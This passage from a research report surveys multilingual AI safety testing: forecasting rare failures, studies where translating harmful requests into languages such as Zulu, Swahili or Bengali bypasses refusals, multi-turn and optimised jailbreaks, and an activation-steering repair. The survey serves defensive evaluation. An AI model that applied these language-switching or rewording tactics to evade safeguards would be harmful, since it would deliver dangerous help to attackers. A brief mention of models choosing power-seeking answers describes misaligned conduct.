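In the example at the start, suppose the language grows from 0.5% of queries to 5%, perhaps because a phone company bundles the assistant with its contracts or because the model has improved enough in the language to be worth using. Failures rise from 2,500 a day to 25,000, with the same model and the same total of ten million queries. The overall failure rate is now 0.25%, which is above the 0.15% limit from the rule of three. The test and the arithmetic were correct, but the limit applied only to the population that the test sampled.

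The probability of a failure therefore depends on both the model and the population of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificially generated prompts made twelve models write excessively long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially depending on how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating any of them as the rate in real use.

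Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. A fairly simple correction is available when a language that the test already covers becomes more common. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test population, a developer can run the forecast for ρ times as many queries. If a language's share grows tenfold and its speakers keep asking the same kinds of things, ρ is at most 10. A developer expecting 100,000 queries would use the row for 1,000,000 in the table above and get 0.05 instead of 0.02.

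This correction fails for a population that the test did not include, because nothing in the test limits ρ. The highest test scores describe only the old population, and the line through them can be straight but far too low. A small test may miss even an established group. If 0.5% of queries are in a particular language, a test of 100 queries has a 61% chance of including none of them. A test of 1,000 queries would include about five, and a line through the ten highest scores may then mix two populations.

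Checking that the test and deployment data look similar overall does not rule out these failures. Schwarzer and Niekum construct pairs of populations that are almost identical on two standard measures of difference but have one-in-N scores that are arbitrarily far apart. They do this by adding a rare group that supplies two of every N queries, which is too few to change averages much but enough to determine the worst case.

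The effect also appeared in a game in which a small model must keep a password secret. Each forecast used 44 attempts to extract the password to predict how successful the best of 891 other attempts would be. When the 44 were all of the mildest type and the 891 were all of other types, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

The forecast can also fail on real prompts without any deliberate shift. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the forecasts for all eleven models were too low, by factors of 5 to 246. These results again come from only 44 test prompts. With 5,000 test prompts and five other measures, such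 as the length of the answer, the average forecast was too high for four of the measures. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecast will err on the safe side.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. It also worked when test and deployment prompts differed, but only because the training included samples from the deployment population, and nobody has such samples for a population that has not yet used the model.

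The best available evidence on how fast the mix of queries changes in practice comes from the replays by Williams and colleagues. They cut old conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release they compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The change in users' conversations explained little of the error. Most of it came from differences between the simulation and the live system, and without those the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Predictions from the much older conversations in WildChat were also tolerably accurate, off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent traffic.

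This is reassuring about gradual change within one large product. But Williams and colleagues left out business customers and developers who build on the model, and they counted misbehaviour across all users together. A language could grow from 0.5% to 5% of queries and become by far the largest source of some failure while the overall rates still looked roughly right. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results do not show robustness to sudden changes in what models can do. Selling the bank's assistant to a public office with unfamiliar software is also a sudden change.

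### Attackers and the weakest setting

Attackers have no reason to send queries in the same proportions as ordinary users. The model in the earlier example gave harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in English and 35% in Swahili. If 99.5% of the requests in a test are in English and the rest are in Swahili, the attack success rate is 10.1%. If the developer then improves the English safety training until only 1% of English requests succeed, the overall rate falls to 1.2%, but an attacker who translates requests into Swahili still succeeds 35% of the time.

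If s_g is the attack success rate in setting g, the test measures the weighted average, Σ w_g · s_g, but an attacker can choose the setting with the highest rate, max s_g. That maximum does not depend on the shares w_g, so a language with almost no users can matter as much as English.

As a product grows, it usually adds languages and connects to more software, which increases the risk of a serious failure. A new setting can be riskier than all the existing ones, and adding it doesn't make those any safer. If a product supports 100 settings and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious gap, the chance that at least one has such a gap is 87%. A widely used product is also a more attractive target, because a working attack reaches more victims.

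Attackers can also retry a request or reword it. If a request has a 1% chance of eliciting a harmful answer on each attempt, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most successful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in ten million to 28%. Translation could plausibly cause similar swings because it changes every word of a request, but the study did not test it.

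Forecasts from a fixed pool of queries do not cover attackers who change their queries in response to the model. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who do not adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, but split their rewritten requests at random into test and deployment sets. Rewordings of the same request could therefore end up in both sets, which makes the task easier than predicting what a new attacker will try.

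The maximum overstates what an attacker gains if the answers are poor. A better measure is s_g · u_g, where u_g is the share of harmful answers good enough to use. Suppose that in a very rare language 60% of harmful requests succeed but only 10% of the answers are usable, which gives 6%. Swahili gives 28% if 80% of its answers are usable, and English stays at its original 10% if all of its answers are. Swahili is then the attacker's best choice of the three. Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation points to the same middle range of languages.

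Attackers also have to find the weak setting first, and hundreds of failed attempts from one account give the developer a chance to notice. Developers can search for weak settings too. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two models should generate test attacks on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could use similar forecasts to compare languages and test more in those where the highest scores rise fastest.

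### One model in many institutions

Suppose twenty public offices each use an AI system that wrongly rejects 5% of applications. If the systems make their mistakes independently, 64% of people who apply to all twenty offices are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost nobody is wrongly rejected by all twenty. If the offices use the same model and it makes the same mistake about the same person every time, only 5% of people are wrongly rejected, but every office rejects them. The average error rate is 5% in both cases. If the shared model's mistakes come from weak Swahili, the people rejected everywhere will mostly be Swahili speakers.

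Researchers call this reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can make a group of decision-makers worse off overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each would use alone. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examine whether it leads to the same people getting bad outcomes everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss of welfare in a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. However, a few people could still lose a lot even if the total loss is small, and the model does not include attackers.

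A weakness can be more useful to attackers when many offices share a model. If twenty offices use unrelated systems, an attack developed against one may work only there, but if they share a model, the attacker can try the same attack on all of them. The offices' defences may still differ, since each can have its own filters, permissions and standing instructions. Standing instructions alone can affect a model's answers. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the probability of choosing a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer depended on which set the model had.

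The main argument for sharing a model is that the vendor can fix it once for everyone. Twenty separate systems would each need their own repair, and the smallest office may never get one. Sharing also makes rare failures easier to find. If each office checks 2,000 cases and the model fails in one case in 4,000, each office has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. Together, the twenty offices check 40,000 cases and should see about ten failures. This only works if they report failures to the vendor and somebody compares the reports.

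A single fix also has limits. The vendor can update a model on its own servers, but not copies that customers have downloaded. A repair based on English examples may leave the same weakness in Swahili, and a faulty update can break the model in all twenty offices at once. Timing matters most for attacks, because a repair the next day is too late if an attack can reach every office within an hour.

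## Experiments with harmful requests in other languages

Researchers usually test whether refusals carry over to another language by translating a set of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Two groups did this with OpenAI's models in 2023 and found that the models gave harmful answers much more often in languages such as Zulu and Bengali than in English. The difference is much smaller in some newer models, and a few models now give harmful answers most often in English.

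### The first results, in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, then sent them to GPT-4 without any jailbreak wording. They translated the answers back into English, and annotators sorted them into harmful answers, refusals and unclear answers, such as nonsense or a mere translation of the request. The table gives percentages for English and six of the other languages.

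| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong than in Zulu but gave fewer harmful answers, because two-thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. This fits Wei and colleagues' account, in which attackers do best in a language that the model understands but has not learned to refuse in.

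The best-known figure from this experiment, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The best single language reached 53%. Later papers tend to omit that the 79% combines four languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for example, gives it as the result of translating requests into low-resource languages. Four attempts succeed more often than one, but that doesn't fully explain the 79%, since the four high-resource languages together reached only 11%.

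Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tried to separate accidental from deliberate harm. They built a test set called MultiJail by collecting 315 harmful requests in English and having native speakers translate them into nine languages. They sent each request alone to test accidental harm, then added a popular jailbreak instruction in English to test deliberate harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and from GPT-4.

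| Language of the request | ChatGPT, accidental | GPT-4, accidental | ChatGPT, deliberate | GPT-4, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| Average of nine other languages | 10.2 | 6.0 | 80.9 | 40.7 |
| At least one language succeeds | 44.8 | 27.3 | 99.4 | 79.1 |

Without the jailbreak, ChatGPT was 16 times as likely to give a harmful answer in other languages as in English. With the jailbreak, it was only 1.1 times as likely, because the jailbreak already worked so well in English. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 10.2% of requests in the three low-resource languages and 3.6% in the three high-resource ones. The differences among the nine languages mostly disappeared when the jailbreak was added.

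The label "accidental" doesn't fit the first case well, because 300 of the 315 requests came from conversations in which people were trying to get harmful output from a model. ChatGPT answered 28% of the Bengali requests harmfully, but a Bengali speaker with ordinary questions would have received harmful answers far less often. The experiment does show that a user could get past the safety training without intending to. It also shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the language, since machine-translated requests got harmful answers slightly more often than human-translated ones (11.2% against 10.2%).

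### How far newer models have closed the gap

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, used the same 520 requests as Yong and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison over time. In the earlier study, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the requests in Bengali and 3.7% in Arabic. In the later one, its successor, GPT-4o, did so for 0.8% and 0.2%. However, people graded the earlier answers, while an LLM judge graded the later ones. The requests had also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. The later study did not test Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the languages in which GPT-4 had done worst.

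Smaller open models still had gaps as large as those found in 2023. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the requests in English and 51.9% in Bengali. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did so for 0.6% in English and 51.2% in Telugu. Both models came out in 2024, so a recent release date doesn't show that a model's refusals carry over to other languages.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00, the maximum, both in English and overall. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower overall than in English. This understates the gap between English and the other three languages, because the overall score includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three.

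Public AI institutes, led by Singapore, found moderate gaps between English and other languages in two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). They tested the models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. The institutes measured the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. In every language, this share was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese also fell behind English, so the gap was not confined to low-resource languages.

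Some of the prompts were harmless and an answer could fail by being irrelevant, so these results are not attack success rates. The models did worst against jailbreaks and best at not helping with intellectual property violations. Most languages had only one test run and a few annotators. Vij and colleagues treat the results as indicative, since the main aim was to develop a common testing method.

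### Bypass rates in 79 languages

Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Migone and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 79 languages and reported mean bypass rates of 21.9% to 44.4%.

These rates cover only the requests that a model handled safely in English. If a model handles 900 of 1,000 requests safely in English but gives unsafe answers to 270 of those 900 in another language, the bypass rate is 30%. If it also gives unsafe answers to 60 of the remaining 100 in that language, the raw unsafe rate across all 1,000 requests is 33%, up from 10% in English.

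The bypass rate leaves out the 40 requests that were unsafe in English and became safe in the other language, so it can be high even if translation makes a model safer overall. It can also be above zero when language has no effect. If every request has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe answer in either language, about 90 of the 900 requests that got safe answers in English will get unsafe ones in the other language, a bypass rate of 10% by chance. Researchers could measure this chance effect by sending every request in English twice and calculating the bypass rate between the two runs.

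The study is connected to Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data. In November 2025, the company announced research on ten models and 79 languages, with 210,000 pairs of models and prompts, or roughly 270 prompts per model and language (Welo Data, 2025). It then named Migone to present its research at a technology conference in Qatar (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data gains if developers conclude that they need more multilingual data. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent replication.

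Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports the largest increases in unsafe answers in two African language families, Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo, the latter of which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The increases were smaller in Austronesian and Indo-European languages, and a language's usual order of subject, verb and object made no meaningful difference. Welo Data suggests that the differences between families reflect how much data is available in each language. That seems plausible, but comparing families cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of everything else that related languages share. Some of the ten models were fairly consistent across languages, while others became much less safe.

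### Models that are least safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the MultiJail requests to 61 model configurations in ten languages. They sampled ten answers each time, 1.9 million in total. Twenty-two of the configurations were least safe in English.

A raw attack success rate can rise because a model is weak, because a language is hard or because a particular request translates badly. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model *j* answers request *i* safely in language *L* is

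P(safe) = σ(α_i · [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

- θ_j is the model's general robustness.
- δ_jL is how much more or less robust that model is in language *L* than in English.
- β_i is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ_L is the difficulty that the language adds to every request for every model.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, for instance because of a bad translation.
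- α_i is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 2, θ is 1.5 and β is 0.5. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. If a poor translation also raises τ to 1, it falls to σ(−1), or 27%. A count of harmful answers would show the drop from 88% to 27%, but not that the translation caused most of it.

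The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and kept the τ values for those requests close to zero. The results depend somewhat on such choices. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, two lists of the 100 largest values of τ shared only about 55 entries on average. The finding about English changed less, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

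The reversal is less widespread than the number 22 suggests, because the 61 configurations are 16 models at up to four sampling settings each. English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. All 16 configurations of xAI's Grok showed the reversal, as did all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were harmful in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of this difference came from the configurations without a reasoning step, where the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

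Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with XSafety, a different set of requests, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations were new to the group, and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it. The reversal therefore occurs on more than one test, but which models show it seems to depend on the requests.

A reversal in the average can hide requests that are still more dangerous in other languages. The share of requests with a τ larger than the general effect of the language was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests with the largest τ tended to involve physical crimes, such as theft, rather than abstract harms, such as discrimination.

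The full response model also predicted results in a language left out of the fitting. Given a random pair of one safe and one unsafe answer, it assigned the safe answer a higher probability of being safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a prediction based only on each model's average. This comparison slightly favors the full model because none of the simpler methods used each request's average across the remaining languages. Still, much of the risk in a new language seems predictable from how dangerous each request is and how robust each model is in other languages.

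*TukaBench* (2026) includes newer models and uses requests adapted to African cultures. The table gives the attack success rate in English and three of the benchmark's seven African languages.

| Model | English | Swahili | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 19.5% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 27.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
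| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.2% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 10.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 follows the pattern found in 2023, while two larger models from the same developer show the reverse. Claude Opus 4.8 also had a perfect score in *AIR-BENCH Live*, yet it gave harmful answers to a fifth of the English requests in this experiment. A model can therefore score perfectly on one test and still give harmful answers on another, at rates that differ between languages.

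The reason some models do worse in English is unclear. One possibility is that requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, since every model received the same translations and only some did worse in English. They also checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages. An LLM found signs of this in only 2.2% of answers, and with those answers removed, Grok still did at least six points worse in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. Developers may also have balanced helpfulness and refusal differently, but nobody has yet tested that explanation by examining the models' internals.

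### When attackers add a jailbreak or keep talking

A model can seem equally safe in two languages when tested with plain requests, yet be less safe in one of them when tested with jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues applied two known jailbreaks to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. One jailbreak rewrites the request in formal logic, and the other surrounds it with a prompt that its inventors had optimised against GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in English and Swahili.

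| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Swahili | Logic, English | Logic, Swahili | Optimised, English | Optimised, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 15.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 80.0 | 12.0 | 99.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 33.0 | 66.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 85.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same share of harmful answers in English and Swahili when the requests were plain. With the optimised prompt, none of its English answers were harmful, but 47.5% of its Swahili answers were. It often recognised the attempt at manipulation in English and refused, but that ability evidently did not carry over to Swahili. Qwen2.5-7B gave more harmful answers in English than in Swahili, probably because it did not understand Swahili well enough to follow the logic jailbreak.

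Atil and colleagues conclude that models are safer in high-resource languages when requests are plain, but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This pattern fits Qwen2.5-7B well but Claude Sonnet 4 poorly, so developers cannot rely on it as a general rule. In *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, the pattern of failures also depended on whether the attack translated the request, mixed languages or changed the script.

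Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested single requests and conversations in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Single requests rarely worked. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek-V3 had a success rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

The paper contrasts these results with the 83.5% rate of unsafe responses that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. But that figure must come from their test with an added jailbreak, because without it ChatGPT averaged 14.9% across the three low-resource languages. Bengali's rate was 28.3%, so Swahili's could have been at most 16.5%. Plain requests may have become less effective since then, but the improvement is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

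Conversations led to harmful answers far more often. Marx and Dunaiski first sent the models machine translations of 55 existing conversations, then had native speakers hold conversations with the same aims. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in a harmful answer.

| Language | Machine-translated script | Native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
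| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

The scripted jailbreaks succeeded most often in English, but the selection favoured that result because every conversation came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already worked in English. A fixed script also cannot be adjusted if a model answers differently in Zulu than it did in English.

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower success rates in Zulu and Xhosa to poor translation, because native speakers raised them by about 12 points. (Their conclusion puts the gain at around 30%, which does not match their results table.) But native speakers of English also raised the English rate by 15 points, where no translation was needed. The native speakers could adapt to each answer, so the gain may come from better tactics rather than better translation. They also tested only three of the seven models. Success depended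 heavily on individual skill, with rates for the three Zulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%, a wider spread than between any two languages in the table.

### Why the results differ so much

Two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show how much results can depend on method. Atil and colleagues found that the model gave harmful answers to 6% of the HarmBench requests in English, 45% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 HarmBench requests in English, and eight (10.7%) each in Swahili and Bengali. Both experiments found the model safer in English, but the gap was about four to five times as large in Atil and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different selections of requests, different translations and different judges, and it is not possible to tell from the published figures which of these mattered most.

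Even careful translations contain serious errors. Deng and colleagues hired native speakers to translate MultiJail. When Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of the translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming it up. The models had little reason to refuse that question, yet the judge marked 57% of their answers to it as unsafe.

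Translation errors do not explain most of the gap. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although serious errors were unusually common among the most extreme values. A correct translation can also lose the harmful meaning. In 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers pointed to a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution that means little elsewhere.

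An LLM rated 45 of the 315 original English requests in MultiJail as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from misusing the user's own credit card. Refusals count as safe, so a model that refuses too much can look safer than one that understands the question and answers it.

**Incoherent answers.** A model may avoid giving a harmful answer only because it doesn't understand the request. *MSTS* (2025), a test that combines text and images, counts such answers as "safe by accident". For MiniCPM-2.6, a small model, they made up 5.0% of answers in English and 47.8% in other languages. For GPT-4o, the figure was 7.0% in both cases. Low attack success rates in rare languages are therefore less reassuring for weak models than for strong ones.

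How researchers treat unclear answers can change the ranking of languages. In the experiment by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of requests in Zulu and 29% in Hmong. If unclear answers are excluded, the rates are 76% and 86%. The first calculation measures how often an attacker gets a harmful answer, and the second measures how often the model complies rather than refuses once it has understood the request. Both are useful, but papers that report different measures are hard to compare.

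Yong, Deng and Atil, each with colleagues, set the models to give their most likely answer every time. This makes an experiment easier to repeat, but Angell and colleagues showed that it hides occasional failures. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per request, they found that models switched between safe and unsafe answers more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. A test with one answer per request may miss more failures in these languages than in English.

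LLM judges can make a model look less safe in one language than in another when it isn't. Suppose a model answers every request safely in both English and Swahili, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the English answers and 7% of the Swahili ones. The model will then appear five percentage points less safe in Swahili. An error of that size could account for many of the gaps in recent models, which are only a few points wide. It could not explain the differences of 40 or 50 points that Yong and colleagues found, and they used human annotators rather than an LLM judge.

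Zhang and colleagues compared three LLM judges on 9,450 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judges scored 0.80 in Korean, 0.78 in English and 0.66 in Javanese. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the measured rate of harmful answers from 28.8% to 32.7% for the least safe model, and from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Checks against human judgement were also limited, because Zhang and colleagues had native speakers for only three languages and relied on Google Translate for the rest, and Atil and colleagues had no Swahili speaker.

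After the institutes' exercise, Vij and colleagues concluded that LLM judges still need human oversight, especially for harms that are subtle or give mixed signals. In Telugu, Swahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, and a judge could easily mistake the warning for a refusal. Models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in languages such as Japanese, Korean and Farsi, whose speakers consider them impolite, so a judge that looks for a clear "no" may miss some refusals. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes an earlier study of 28 languages in which LLM judges also struggled with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions.

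None of these experiments measured how much the harmful answers would help an attacker. Yong and colleagues translated GPT-4's answers back into English and found that many were coherent and on topic, but that an English jailbreak produced more detailed ones. The language of the answer can matter as much as the language of the request. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), attacks with Punjabi requests about illegal activities succeeded 68.9% of the time, and 82.2% of the time when the model had to answer in English. The model may therefore seem safer in Punjabi partly because it has difficulty writing the language. Usefulness matters most for biological, chemical and advanced cyber attacks, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that tests of these dangers are especially concentrated in English.

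## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The answer alone is not enough to tell which. Fixing the first problem probably requires new training data, but the second may only require a better link between recognition and refusal. Studies of open models' internal activity mostly find that the models recognise the harm but do not refuse, though in the languages where the models are weakest, recognition seems to fail too.

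### How researchers measure recognition

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents a token as a list of numbers, called *activations* (3,584 of them in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B). Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then average each set. The *harmfulness direction* v points from the harmless average μ_N to the harmful average μ_H and has length 1:

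v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

A request with activations h gets the harmfulness score s = h · v, the projection of h onto the harmfulness direction v. Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (5, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. A new request at (4, 2) scores 4.4, slightly closer to the harmful average.

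Researchers use the AUC to measure how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A model may still comply with a request that has a high score. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of a request group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the tokens after the request group by whether the model refuses. Researchers therefore strengthen or weaken the harmfulness direction, as they do the refusal direction, to test whether it affects behaviour.

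### Recognised but answered anyway

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, applies this method to three open models in 23 languages. It counts a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl's archive and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of 572 translated harmful requests that each model refused.

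| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they could still usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen in Amharic was an exception, refusing 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

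Aziz and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. The scores distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model answered most of the harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, which could explain why the model refused fewer of them.

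Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2. In Swahili, the averages are 5 and 0. Scores in each of these four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Requests refused | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, threshold of 6 | 99.6% | 25% |
| Harmless, threshold of 6 | 0.4% | almost none |
| Harmful, threshold of 2.5 | almost all | 95% |
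| Harmless, threshold of 2.5 | 37% | 5% |

The Swahili scores separate harmful from harmless requests very well, with an AUC of 0.99, but the English threshold misses three-quarters of the harmful Swahili requests. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for all languages would make the model refuse over a third of harmless English requests, so each language needs its own threshold.

Models behave somewhat as if they refused whenever a single score passed a fixed threshold, although they don't literally work this way. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harmfulness direction in Qwen, the model refused more often in low-resource languages. Refusals in these languages took more strengthening to peak than refusals in high-resource languages, and the model still answered some harmful requests.

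### Repair by recalibration

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to design a repair that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The repair strengthens the harmfulness direction for requests the classifier marks as harmful and removes it for the rest.

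They compared the repair with two earlier methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, giving all three the same data. Each method's score is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, averaged over three models and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
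| Recalibration | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

Neither earlier method improved on the unmodified model, so the fairest measure of the gain is the rise from 34.0 to 54.5. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama, whose score rose from 26.6 to 41.5 with them but fell to 19.0 without them. Collecting 64 examples takes little work compared with retraining a model.

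The repair also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests that native speakers of Indonesian and related languages wrote or edited. Refusal rates rose from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model.

A better threshold would not fix every remaining failure. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of such requests, but the model answered them anyway. Aziz and colleagues report that the repair did not reduce the models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. But most of those scores were between 23% and 34% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, so the models had little ability to lose. The LLM judge also tended to mistake answers for refusals, which probably makes all the refusal rates somewhat too high.

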